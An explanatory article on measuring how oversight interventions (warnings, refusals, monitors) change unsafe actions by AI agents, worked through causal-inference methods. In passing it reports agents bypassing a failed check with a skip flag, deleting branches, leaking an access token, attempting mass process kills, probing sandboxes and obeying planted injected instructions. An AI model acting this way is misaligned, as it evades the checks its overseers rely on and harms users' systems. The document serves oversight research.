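# Estimating the causal effects of oversight on AI agents during multi-step tasks

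## Oversight as a sequence of interventions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, so the model can run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages as well as write text. Agents now work through tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps. Many deployments add an overseer (a person, a second model or a set of fixed rules) that checks the steps as they happen and intervenes in some. Researchers who study the causal effects of oversight try to determine what those interventions change, and above all whether they prevent unsafe actions the agent would otherwise have taken.

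The effects of oversight are hard to estimate because an overseer intervenes repeatedly in the same piece of work, and each intervention changes the work the overseer must judge later. Doctors face the same problem when they adjust a patient's drugs based on how the patient responded to earlier ones. The epidemiologist James Robins published a general theory for this situation in 1986, and people who study AI oversight have largely borrowed its vocabulary.

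### One episode, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with the old one, so the context (the text the model reads before each step) grows with each tool call. When the context gets too long, the program replaces it with a condensed version. The loop stops when the model produces a message to the user, which may be an answer or a question.

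An *episode* is one complete run of an agent on one task; many papers call it a "trajectory". A *decision point* is a moment in the episode when the overseer could intervene, most often after the agent has proposed a tool call and before the program executes it. An *intervention* is whatever the overseer does at a decision point. It usually reaches the agent as text added to the context, so it can influence every later step, including steps that seem unrelated to it.

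Warnings are the mildest intervention because the agent can still do anything it could do before. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that scans the outside content read by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Suppose the agent fetches a web page that contains an order to ignore its instructions and run a script from a stranger's server. The filter lets the page through but adds a warning to distrust the content and go back to what the user asked for.

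Refusing a tool call takes an option away from the agent. In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skips the check. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a separate model that judges proposed actions, to block such calls. The agent receives the refusal in place of the tool's result, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, and the episode continues.

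A clarifying question brings in information from outside the agent's existing context. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer model on an agent that handles orders for simulated retail customers. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as one to cancel an order, the reviewer can approve it, replace it with another call, or ask the customer for more details. The customer's reply is added to the context, so the agent may base its next proposal on a fact it would not otherwise have had.

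Let Y equal 1 if an unsafe action occurs by the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. Examples of unsafe actions in Anthropic's log include an agent deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and another uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An attempt that the overseer blocks does not count as an unsafe action, so measuring how often agents attempt such actions would require a different Y.

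### Potential outcomes, policies and estimands

Suppose the overseer warned an agent and the episode ended safely. Whether the warning caused the safe ending depends on how the episode would have ended without it. Let Y(1) be the episode's outcome with the warning and Y(0) its outcome without it. These are the episode's *potential outcomes*, and the warning had an effect on this episode if the two differ. We can observe only one of them, so Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, use averages. The average effect here is the share of episodes that would end in an unsafe action if the overseer warned in all of them, minus the share if it warned in none.

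With two decision points, each episode has four potential outcomes, written Y(a₁, a₂), where each a is 1 for an intervention and 0 for none. For example, Y(1, 0) is the outcome if the overseer intervenes at the first point but not at the second.

Fixed sequences like this describe real overseers poorly, because real overseers look at what the agent has done before deciding whether to intervene. The *history* at a decision point is everything recorded in the episode before the current choice: the task, the steps so far, the agent's latest proposal and any earlier interventions. An *oversight policy* is a rule that determines, for each history, whether to intervene or with what probability. For example, "refuse the call if the agent is trying to skip a check" is a policy, and so is "always warn, never refuse", even though it ignores the history.

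The number of policies grows fast with the number of decision points. Consider two decision points, where the context before the second can only look risky or calm. With two choices at the first point and four ways of responding to the context at the second, there are eight deterministic policies. These form 28 pairs, and each pair defines a causal effect. Hernán and Robins conclude that treatments that vary over time have no single causal effect, and that the term has a meaning only when someone names the strategies to compare. A study's *estimand* is the exact causal quantity it is meant to estimate.

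### The diagram for two decision points

A causal diagram has a letter for each variable and an arrow for each possible direct effect. Didelez points out in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* that the missing arrows are the strong claims, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect.

Take the agent whose deployment command failed a check. A₁ is the first intervention, a warning after the failure. L is the context that follows, which for simplicity is risky if the agent now proposes to skip the check and calm if it proposes something else. A₂ is the second intervention, a refusal of that proposal. Y is the outcome, and U is the agent's disposition, which nobody records. The arrows are these:

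- A₁ → L: the warning can change what the agent proposes next.
- L → A₂: the overseer looks at the proposal before deciding whether to refuse it.
- A₁ → A₂: earlier oversight can change later oversight directly. In Claude Code, three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in a human.
- A₁ → Y, L → Y and A₂ → Y: both interventions and the context can affect whether an unsafe action occurs.
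- U → L and U → Y: a reckless disposition shows in the next proposal, and again in later steps.

The "disposition" U is anything absent from the record that makes risky steps more likely throughout an episode, such as a quirk of the task or an unlogged change of model version. It need not be psychological. Hidden reasoning is probably part of U. In Bolin's Codex example, the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block. Both go into the next prompt, but an outsider with the log can read only the summary.

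No arrow runs from U to A₁ or A₂. The overseer can react to the disposition only through what shows in L.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the intervention and the outcome. L confounds the effect of the refusal because the overseer refuses mostly when the agent proposes something risky, and episodes with risky proposals tend to end worse anyway. Episodes with a refusal could therefore contain more unsafe actions than episodes without one, even if every refusal helped.

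For the warning, L is a *mediator*, a variable on a causal path from the intervention to the outcome. If the warning works, it is probably in large part because it makes the agent's next proposal more careful.

L is also a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes, in this case A₁ and U. Holding a collider fixed creates a spurious link between its causes. For example, among episodes in which the context was calm after the first decision, those without a warning involve mostly careful agents, while those with a warning include more reckless ones. Reckless agents take more unsafe actions later, so the warning can look harmful even though it only helped. Didelez suggests that the same structure could explain an analysis in which smoking appeared to protect people from dying of COVID. The analysis adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes and which may share other, unmeasured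 causes with death.

When an earlier intervention changes a confounder of a later one, as A₁ does here by changing L, statisticians call this *treatment-confounder feedback*. *Time-varying confounding*, a chapter of lecture notes from Oxford, explains why regressing the outcome on both interventions then gives biased estimates. Omitting L from the regression leaves the second intervention confounded, but including it blocks the path through which the first intervention affects the outcome. The size of the bias depends on how strongly the variables affect one another.

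### Four assumptions

The data can still determine the average potential outcomes, provided that the analyst uses a suitable method and four assumptions hold.

*Consistency* means that the outcome observed after an intervention is the potential outcome for that intervention. It fails when one label covers several different acts. For example, if a log uses "refused" for both a bare error message and a refusal with a reason and a suggested alternative, then "the outcome if the overseer had refused" has no definite value.

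*Sequential exchangeability* means that, given the recorded history, whether the overseer intervenes now is independent of the potential outcomes. In the diagram, Y(a₁, a₂) must be independent of A₁, and of A₂ among episodes with the same first intervention and the same L. Deciding each intervention by coin toss guarantees this. The condition fails if a human reviewer refuses a call because a colleague mentioned on the phone that the database is live. The database's status affects both the refusal and the danger, but the log doesn't record it. This adds an arrow from U to A₂.

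*Positivity*, or overlap, means that every choice the policy under study would make had some chance of occurring in the data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a class of actions, among them sending secrets to an outside party, that the classifier should never approve. If that rule works as designed, the logs cannot show what follows when such an action is allowed. Actions that only read files bypass the classifier, so the logs contain no classifier refusals of them and cannot be used to estimate the effect of a policy that would refuse some. Positivity needs to hold only for histories that could arise under the policy being studied.

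*No interference* means that an intervention in one episode does not change the outcome of another. Anthropic reports that an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Had they run, they would have changed the episode of any other agent working on those jobs, so the decision in one episode would have affected outcomes in several.

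Didelez writes that, of these four assumptions, only positivity can be checked against the data. The others concern unobserved outcomes or unrecorded influences, so an analyst has to defend them using knowledge of how the data were generated. A randomised design makes sequential exchangeability much easier to defend, but it helps less with consistency and not at all with the assumption of no interference.

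### Several effects of one warning

Even with all four assumptions in place, "does the warning work?" has more than one answer, because the result depends on what the overseer does afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these shares of episodes would end in an unsafe action under each fixed sequence:

| | Next call goes through | Overseer refuses next call |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 12% |
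| Warning | 20% | 10% |

If the overseer never refuses a later call, the warning prevents an unsafe action in 10 out of 100 episodes. If the overseer always refuses the next call, the warning prevents one in only 2, because the refusal alone would have stopped most of the unsafe actions.

Suppose an overseer relaxes after giving a warning, refusing the next call at random 80% of the time without a warning but only 20% of the time after one. The unsafe share is then 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 30 = 15.6% without the warning and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18% with it. The warning raises risk by 2.4 points, even though it lowers risk in both columns of the table. This increase is a real effect of the warning under this overseer, because warning the agent leads to fewer refusals. Didelez writes the quantity as Y(a₁) = Y(a₁, A₂), where a₁ is the first intervention, set by the study, and A₂ is the second, left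 at the value it would naturally take.

Someone deciding whether to deploy oversight at all might prefer to compare whole policies. Compared with never intervening, always warning and then always refusing cuts the unsafe share from 30% to 10%. The warning alone cuts it by 10 points and the refusal alone by 18, so adding their separate effects would overstate the combined 20-point reduction.

Claude Code's limit on refusals creates the same dependence in a real product. After the third refusal in a row, a human takes over if the session is interactive, but the program terminates the process if the session is unattended. The third refusal therefore has a different effect on unsafe actions in each setting, even if the agent proposed the same call and the classifier blocked it for the same reason.

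## Why comparing logged episodes misleads

Deployed agents log their steps, so the obvious way to check whether oversight works is to sort logged episodes by whether the overseer intervened and compare how often each group ended in an unsafe action. The logs already exist, so this comparison takes little work. There are many of them, which helps because serious unsafe actions are probably rare. They also come from real use, whereas an agent in an experiment works on tasks that a researcher picked and may behave differently on them.

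Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, make the best case for observation. They argue that controlled tests alone cannot establish which behaviours arise in ordinary work, how often, or what precedes them. Their model is the Nurses' Health Study, which recorded whether women smoked and then tracked who had a stroke. Researchers cannot assign people to smoke. They think many agent behaviours are also hard to assign, because an agent that explores on an experimenter's instructions mostly shows that it follows instructions.

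In a trial of the method, 200 agents running on nine models were each given the same 18 tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and their behavior was scored from automatic logs. An agent counted as curious if it opened a file in its task folder that the task didn't need, and as probing if it went further, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocks. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing later in that task were 1.96 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of probing events.

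That condition may not hold, because something about a particular run could lead an agent both to open extra files and to search the system. Locking the extra files would then do little to reduce the searching. Jiang and Colditz warn about unmeasured confounding and against reading such associations causally without further assumptions. Their reason for observing rather than experimenting is also weaker for oversight than for curiosity. The overseer issues the warnings, so a program can decide at random whether to issue one without changing the warning itself.

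Logs remain useful for finding where unsafe actions happen and how often. Sawarni and colleagues similarly hold that recorded runs can reveal points where an overseer might intervene but cannot by themselves identify the effect of intervening there.

### Overseers intervene when things already look bad

This example uses 1,000 invented episodes, each with two points at which the overseer may give a warning. A coin flip decides whether the overseer gives the first warning (A₁). The context that follows (L) is risky in 60% of episodes without the first warning and 20% of episodes with it. Otherwise it is calm. The overseer gives the second warning (A₂) in 80% of risky contexts and 20% of calm ones. In risky contexts, 60% of episodes end in an unsafe action without the second warning and 40% with it. In calm contexts, 20% end in an unsafe action without the second warning and 10% with it. The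 first warning affects the outcome only by changing the context and, through it, the overseer's next choice.

If the episodes fall out in exactly these proportions, the log contains the following:

| First warning | Context | Second warning | Episodes | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Risky | No | 60 | 36 |
| No | Risky | Yes | 240 | 96 |
| No | Calm | No | 160 | 32 |
| No | Calm | Yes | 40 | 4 |
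| Yes | Risky | No | 20 | 12 |
| Yes | Risky | Yes | 80 | 32 |
| Yes | Calm | No | 320 | 64 |
| Yes | Calm | Yes | 80 | 8 |

The second warning lowers the risk of an unsafe ending by 20 percentage points in risky contexts and by 10 in calm ones, but comparing episodes with and without it makes it look harmful. Of the 440 episodes with a second warning, 140 (31.8%) ended unsafely, compared with 144 (25.7%) of the 560 without one. The comparison misleads because risky contexts were much more common among the episodes with a second warning (320 of 440) than among those without one (80 of 560).

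Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*, which means that the reason for giving a treatment is linked to the outcome. Doctors often prescribe insulin in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can seem to cause heart attacks. Severe depression makes both SSRI prescriptions and suicidal thoughts more likely, so SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, can seem to cause suicidal thoughts. Both cases appear in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

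*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a primer on studying drug effects, lists measuring disease severity among its remedies. Here, the equivalent is comparing episodes with the same context. This works for the second warning. The analyst finds 40% against 60% in risky contexts and 10% against 20% in calm ones, and both differences are correct. An analyst who has recorded what the overseer saw can therefore correct the raw comparison. This method has problems when the analyst wants to estimate the effect of both warnings together.

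### Adjusting for the context removes part of the effect

Suppose we want to know how much always warning reduces unsafe actions compared with never warning. The simplest approach is to compare the episodes in which the overseer happened to do one or the other. Of the 160 episodes with both warnings, 40 ended badly (25.0%), and of the 220 with neither, 68 did (30.9%), a difference of only 5.9 percentage points.

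This comparison has the same flaw as the one above. Under a policy of always warning, 20% of episodes would reach a risky context, but half of the 160 episodes that got both warnings did, because a risky context usually prompts the second warning. Under a policy of never warning, 60% of episodes would reach a risky context, but only 27% of the 220 episodes with no warnings did. So the analyst compares warned episodes that are riskier than always warning would produce with unwarned episodes that are less risky than never warning would produce.

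Holding L fixed worked for the second warning, so it is natural to try it here. Episodes with both warnings do 20 points better than episodes with neither in risky contexts, and 10 points better in calm ones. Since 400 of the 1,000 episodes had a risky context, the weighted average difference is 14 points.

The true effect is 28 points, as the next section derives. Holding L fixed captures only half of it because the first warning works entirely by making risky contexts rarer. Comparing risky episodes only with risky ones, and calm only with calm, necessarily removes that benefit and leaves only the effect of the second warning.

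Because of treatment-confounder feedback, the analyst in this example gets a wrong answer whether they ignore L or adjust for it. Logging a million episodes would make both estimates more precise without removing the bias.

Because the first warning was randomised, comparing episodes with and without it gives a sound estimate of its effect, given how this overseer behaves afterwards. Of the 500 episodes with a first warning, 23.2% ended in an unsafe action, compared with 33.6% of the 500 without one, a difference of 10.4 percentage points. That difference depends on the overseer's second warnings, which it gave in 280 of the episodes without a first warning but only 160 of those with one. It therefore doesn't estimate the effect of always warning compared with never warning.

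The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) says that adjusting for variables the treatment can affect is almost always a bad idea, and that researchers often do it without noticing. Its example is a study of how education affects wages that uses data only on people with jobs. Education affects who has a job, so limiting the data to these people already adjusts for a consequence of education.

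Analysts can easily bias a comparison by accident when they filter agent logs. They might keep only episodes in which the agent finished the task, to exclude crashes, or only those with at least ten tool calls, to exclude trivial ones. Either filter can cause bias because a warning can change whether the agent finishes and how many calls it makes.

### A warning with no effect can look harmful

Holding L fixed can remove part of a real effect and, because L is a collider, can also make an effect appear where none exists.

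In another 1,000 invented episodes, a coin flip again decides whether the agent gets a single warning. The agent is reckless (U = 1) in half of the episodes and careful (U = 0) in the other half, and the log does not record which. Reckless agents end in an unsafe action 60% of the time and careful ones 20% of the time, with or without the warning. The warning changes only how the next step looks. Without it, the context looks risky for every reckless agent and half of the careful ones. With it, the careful agents stop making proposals that look risky, so the context looks risky only for the reckless ones.

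Of the 500 unwarned episodes, 375 have a risky context. Reckless agents account for 250 of these, and 150 of those end unsafely. Careful agents account for the other 125, and 25 of those end unsafely. The rate of unsafe endings in risky contexts is therefore 175 out of 375, or 46.7%. Of the 500 warned episodes, 250 have a risky context, all with reckless agents, and 60% of these end unsafely. An analyst who looks only at risky contexts would conclude that the warning raises the risk by 13.3 percentage points.

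The calm contexts don't offset this, because they contain only careful agents, whose rate of unsafe actions is 20% with or without a warning. Averaged over both contexts, the warning appears to add about 8 percentage points of risk. The raw comparison, which ignores context, correctly shows no effect, since 40% of episodes end in an unsafe action whether or not the agent was warned.

The coin flip makes the warned and unwarned groups similar overall, but that similarity can be lost once the analyst selects episodes based on something that happened after the flip. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example. If a treatment saves more weak patients than the control does, the treated survivors are weaker on average, so comparing only survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is.

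In this example the analyst can avoid the error by ignoring L. That no longer works if there is a second warning that depends on L, because L then confounds the second warning's effect. Bates, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Regression with Residuals*, simulated this situation with 100,000 data points, two treatments that had no effect on the outcome, and a hidden variable that affected both the outcome and the covariate measured between the treatments. Ordinary regression on both treatments and the covariate still found an effect of the first treatment, and this false effect grew with the strength of the link between that treatment and the covariate.

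Bates and colleagues call such hidden variables "phantoms" rather than unmeasured confounders because they don't influence who gets treated. Even if the logs recorded all the information the overseer used, so that no unmeasured confounding remained, an ordinary regression could still give a wrong answer.

### Judges that can see how the episode went

A common alternative to statistical analysis of logs is to give a language model the full record of a failed episode and ask which step was to blame. This judge also has access to events that came after the step it is evaluating.

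He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tested whether that access changes the verdict. Their agents had to find the files in a code repository that were relevant to a reported problem. The full study covers 499 such episodes from 12 repositories. For 70 of these episodes, they had the same judge model assign blame under two conditions, using the same scoring instructions and varying only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring.

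With later steps visible, the judge moved the blame to a later step in 59 of the 70 episodes and kept it on the same step in 10. To compare episodes of different lengths, He and colleagues divided each step's number by the total number of steps. On that scale, the blame moved later by an average of 0.537 (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610), more than half the length of an episode. They repeated the test with three different judge models, and on the 23 episodes that all three had scored, the shifts were 0.534, 0.435 and 0.394.

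He et al. call this collider bias, since the later steps are consequences of the step being judged. The experiment is strong evidence that judges use later information, and it doesn't depend on knowing which step really caused the failure. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the judge may just have picked the evidence that looked most relevant, much of which comes late. When the main judge could see everything, 90% of its verdicts fell on steps that opened or revealed one of the correct files, although only 41% of all steps did so.

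The experiment also can't establish that the verdicts made without seeing later steps were right. He and colleagues tried to measure the effects of individual steps by replaying episodes, but none of their 190 estimates remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Some questions legitimately take the outcome as given. Someone investigating a particular accident, for example, may ask whether it would have happened anyway, which is a different estimand from the average effect of a step given the history before it. An overseer deciding when to intervene has only that history, so the average effect is the more useful quantity, and a judge who has seen the full record is poorly placed to estimate it.

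### Credit for prevention on a fixed recording

Developers of safety monitors usually want to know how much harm their monitor would prevent, and many test it on recordings of finished episodes. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads each proposed action and outputs Continue, Ask or Stop, and evaluated it on 4,033 recorded episodes from five benchmarks. In each unsafe recording, they marked the "last preventable step", the latest step at which intervening would still prevent the harm. The monitor fails on a recording if it has not intervened by then.

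By this measure the smaller version of the monitor failed on 27.6% of unsafe recordings and the larger one on 21.7%. Gu and colleagues write that the larger version "prevents harm at the level of frontier models".

The score measures whether the monitor raised a flag in time. The agents in the recordings never received a question or a refusal, so the recordings don't show what they would have done after one. A clarifying question counts as an intervention if the monitor also rates the risk at 50 or more, even though nobody answers it. In potential-outcomes terms, each recording shows the outcome without the intervention, and the scoring rule assumes that the outcome with it would have been safe.

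That assumption is fine for some monitors. *SafeMCP* (2026) argues that a guardrail which can only stop the agent behaves the same on a recording as it would live, because it only cuts the same episode short. This seems right as long as the stop is final and the outcome is measured only within that episode. If the user restarts the task with a reworded request, the harm may happen in the next episode instead. Guardrails that make the agent try again or take away some of its tools change what the agent does afterwards, so the *SafeMCP* evaluation runs those live.

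*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests one guardrail on recorded episodes and in live runs. On recordings of long unsafe episodes, the guardrail intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time. In a separate live evaluation, the safety rate was 72.92%. The two tests used different tasks and measures, so the gap between them is not an estimate of how much the recordings overstate the guardrail's performance. The results also give no basis for reading 96.3% as the share of harm prevented.

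Better analysis of the same recordings cannot solve this problem in general, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves. The paper constructs two systems that produce identical recordings when nothing blocks them, and a judge that performs equally well on both. After a block, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A method that uses only the unblocked recordings and the judge's scores cannot distinguish the two systems, so it cannot determine how much intervention would keep both safe.

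Ray also ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate, a rule that blocks tool calls based on a judge's score. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. An evaluation using only recordings of the ungated runs could at best have counted the 34 and the 29, and would have missed the attacks that succeeded only with the gate. Some of those missed attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than a reaction to being blocked, but such variation may also explain some of the attacks that succeeded only without the gate.

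Unnecessary interventions make this comparison more misleading, and a good detection score doesn't rule them out. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied agents that read text containing a planted malicious instruction. The agents obeyed it in 141 of 240 episodes and ignored it in the rest. Sinha trained a monitor on the agents' internal activations, using both attacked and clean episodes. The monitor separated attacked episodes from clean ones perfectly, even when the agent had ignored the attack. It scored 0.629 at telling obedience from refusal, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An overseer acting on that monitor would often interrupt agents that would have behaved safely anyway.

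Those interruptions can lower task success. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic model that predicted failures with a score of 0.94 on the same scale. When the critic intervened, either by undoing the agent's last action or by adding a warning, one agent's success rate on a set of question-answering tasks fell by about 26 points, while another's barely changed.

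They explain this with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by p·r − (1 − p)·d. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention turned about 12% of failures into successes (r) and about 56% of successes into failures (d). It still helped a little, because the agent failed about 89% of tasks without the critic and so had few successes to lose. On the full set of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

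The same arithmetic applies to unsafe actions, where p is often small. If 2% of episodes would end in an unsafe action without oversight, a monitor that rescued all of them would still do net harm if its interventions made slightly more than 2% of the other episodes unsafe. Recordings of unmonitored agents can be used to estimate p, but not r or d, which depend on how agents respond to being interrupted.

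## The three g-methods, worked through

In the two-warning example, the analyst got the wrong answer whether they ignored the context between the warnings or adjusted for it. The g-formula, inverse probability weighting and g-estimation all give the right answer. James Robins introduced all three, partly with collaborators, and epidemiologists call them the g-methods. The "g" stands for "generalised", because the methods can evaluate both fixed sequences of treatments and rules that respond to how a patient is doing.

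### Smelter workers and HIV patients

Robins trained as a doctor and co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale. When he testified in workers' compensation cases, he regularly had to say whether chemicals at work had more probably than not caused a worker's illness or death. In *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount that he took statistics classes to find out how to answer, and learned that most biostatisticians accepted only randomised trials as evidence of causation. Such a trial would have been unethical in these cases because it would have exposed workers to suspected poisons.

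Workers who become ill tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to the chemical. Employment status therefore affects later exposure and also predicts death. If the chemical makes people ill, earlier exposure also affects employment status, which creates treatment-confounder feedback. The people with the longest exposure are those who stayed healthy enough to keep working, so a harmful chemical can look safe.

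Robins published his solution in 1986, in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. He showed that standard analyses can underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for employment status. He then reanalysed deaths among copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that the exposure raised mortality from lung cancer and from all causes, which the standard methods had failed to detect. His work on time-varying treatments didn't reach a major statistics journal until 1992, after many rejections.

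HIV treatment later became the usual teaching example. In *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) consider the drug AZT and the CD4 count, a blood count of the immune cells that HIV destroys. The count predicts survival, doctors use it to decide when to start AZT, and earlier AZT changes it. The CD4 count therefore has the same role as the context L in the two-warning example.

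Ideal data would come from a trial like the one Richardson and Rotnitzky describe, which randomises both treatments but lets the probability of the second depend on the first treatment and on the blood count. Robins thought of this as five trials in one. The two-warning example has the same structure, with one trial of the first warning and four smaller trials of the second, one for each combination of first warning and context. In each small trial the overseer warns with a fixed probability (80% in risky contexts, 20% in calm ones), so simply comparing outcomes with and without the second warning is valid within that trial. Combining the five results is harder, and the g-methods are three ways to do it.

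### The g-formula

The first policy is never to warn. Without a first warning, 60% of episodes reach a risky context. Without a second warning, 60% of risky episodes and 20% of calm ones end in an unsafe action. The risk under this policy is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

If the overseer always warns, only 20% of episodes reach a risky context. After the second warning, the risk of an unsafe action is 40% in those episodes and 10% in the rest, so the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16. Always warning prevents an unsafe action in 28 of every 100 episodes.

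The general rule for two decision points is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂],

where the sum runs over the possible contexts l. In words, the analyst averages the risk over L as L would be distributed under the chosen first warning.

The naive analyses used the same risks but averaged them over the wrong mix of contexts. The g-formula averages them over a mix that depends on the first warning but not on the second.

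The formula also covers policies that respond to the context. The analyst only has to put in whichever second action the policy would choose in each context. Here is the share of episodes that would end in an unsafe action under each of the eight deterministic policies:

| | No second warning | Second warning only if calm | Second warning only if risky | Always a second warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
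| No first warning | 44% | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| First warning | 28% | 20% | 24% | 16% |

An overseer who wants to interrupt less could always give the first warning and repeat it only in risky contexts. This policy has a risk of 24% and uses 120 warnings per 100 episodes instead of 200. Counting unsafe endings in the raw log won't give any of these figures unless the policy happens to match what the overseer did.

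Didelez notes that two treatments are enough to show the main difficulties, but real episodes have many more decision points, and the sum then runs over every possible sequence of contexts. Ten binary contexts already make 1,024 sequences. Analysts usually simulate instead, in steps that the teaching notes *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* set out:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the full history.
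2. For each decision point, fit a model that predicts the next context from the history so far.
3. Simulate a large number of episodes, drawing each context from its model and setting each intervention to whatever the policy dictates.
4. Predict the outcome of each simulated episode and average the predictions.

Predicting whole contexts is hard when a context contains many variables. *Identification and inference on the average treatment effect of a time-varying intervention* (Benkeser, Carone and Kessler, 2018) explains an alternative that works backwards through ordinary regressions. To estimate the outcome of always warning, the analyst regresses the outcome on the context among episodes with both warnings, which gives predictions of 40% for risky contexts and 10% for calm ones. They then apply these predictions to all 500 episodes with a first warning, including those that got no second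 warning. After the first warning, 100 of these episodes were risky and 400 were calm, so the average prediction is 16%. This gives the same answer without a model of how contexts arise.

### The g-null paradox

The g-formula is exact when the analyst can read every number off a table, as above. When histories are more complicated, the analyst has to estimate those numbers with regression models, and models that look reasonable can yield a nonzero estimate when there is no effect.

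In the earlier example, a useless warning made risky contexts rarer but looked harmful within them. These two patterns cancel in the exact g-formula, which gives a risk of 40% both without the warning (0.75 × 46.7% + 0.25 × 20%) and with it (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%).

Now suppose that warnings vary in strength, and that neither the first (strength a₁) nor the second (strength a₂) has any effect on unsafe actions. An analyst picks two standard models: a linear one for the outcome, and a logistic one, which produces an S-shaped curve, for the chance of a risky context. Putting them into the g-formula gives an estimated risk of

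θ₀ + θ₁ × S(β₀ + β₁a₁) + θ₂a₂ + θ₃a₁,

where S is the S-shaped curve and the θs and βs are numbers fitted to the data. Since the first warning has no effect, the estimate shouldn't change with a₁. But a straight line can't cancel an S-shaped curve at every strength. The a₁ terms disappear only if θ₃ is zero and either θ₁ or β₁ is zero as well. If θ₁ were zero, the context would not predict the outcome, and if β₁ were zero, the warning would not change the context. Both are false in this example. The two models therefore cannot both be right, and with enough data the analyst is virtually certain to find a "statistically significant" effect of a useless warning.

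This is the *g-null paradox*, which Robins and Wasserman described in 1997. It can arise even in a perfectly randomised experiment, because randomisation fixes the probabilities of the warnings but not the shapes of the other two models. If warnings are either on or off, the terms can cancel, but only if certain coefficients match exactly.

In *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021) simulated studies of 10,000 people in which the treatment had no effect on an outcome that averaged 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In the scenario with a continuous treatment and the longest follow-up, the simplest models estimated an effect of about 50 on average, and essentially none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero. The most flexible models had an average error of 13.5 in the other direction, and 73% of their intervals contained zero, which is a large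 improvement but still well short of 95%.

McGrath and colleagues show that the paradox also appears when the second treatment works and the first doesn't. Their advice to avoid overly simple models seems especially relevant to agent logs, which can contain far more than 10,000 episodes. More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, so the false effect looks more certain.

### Inverse probability weighting

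Weighting avoids modelling the outcome or the contexts. It requires only a model of the overseer.

Of the 300 episodes that had no first warning and reached a risky context, the overseer left only 60 without a second warning. Those 60 are the only evidence of what happens in risky contexts when nobody warns, and they have to stand in for many similar episodes in which the overseer did warn. So the analyst counts each one several times. The weight of an episode is one divided by the probability that it would get the warnings it got, given its history:

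W = 1 / [P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁, L)].

For a risky episode with no warnings, the coin flip gives 0.5 and the overseer holds back 20% of the time, so the weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10. For a calm one it is 1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. These are the weights for the two policies of interest:

| Warnings | Context | Episodes | Unsafe | Weight | Weighted episodes | Weighted unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
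| Neither | Risky | 60 | 36 | 10 | 600 | 360 |
| Neither | Calm | 160 | 32 | 2.5 | 400 | 80 |
| Both | Risky | 80 | 32 | 2.5 | 200 | 80 |
| Both | Calm | 80 | 8 | 10 | 800 | 80 |

In the weighted episodes, never warning leads to 440 unsafe endings per 1,000 and always warning leads to 160, which matches the g-formula. The mix of contexts is also right, with 60% of the weighted episodes with no warnings being risky and 20% of those with both warnings.

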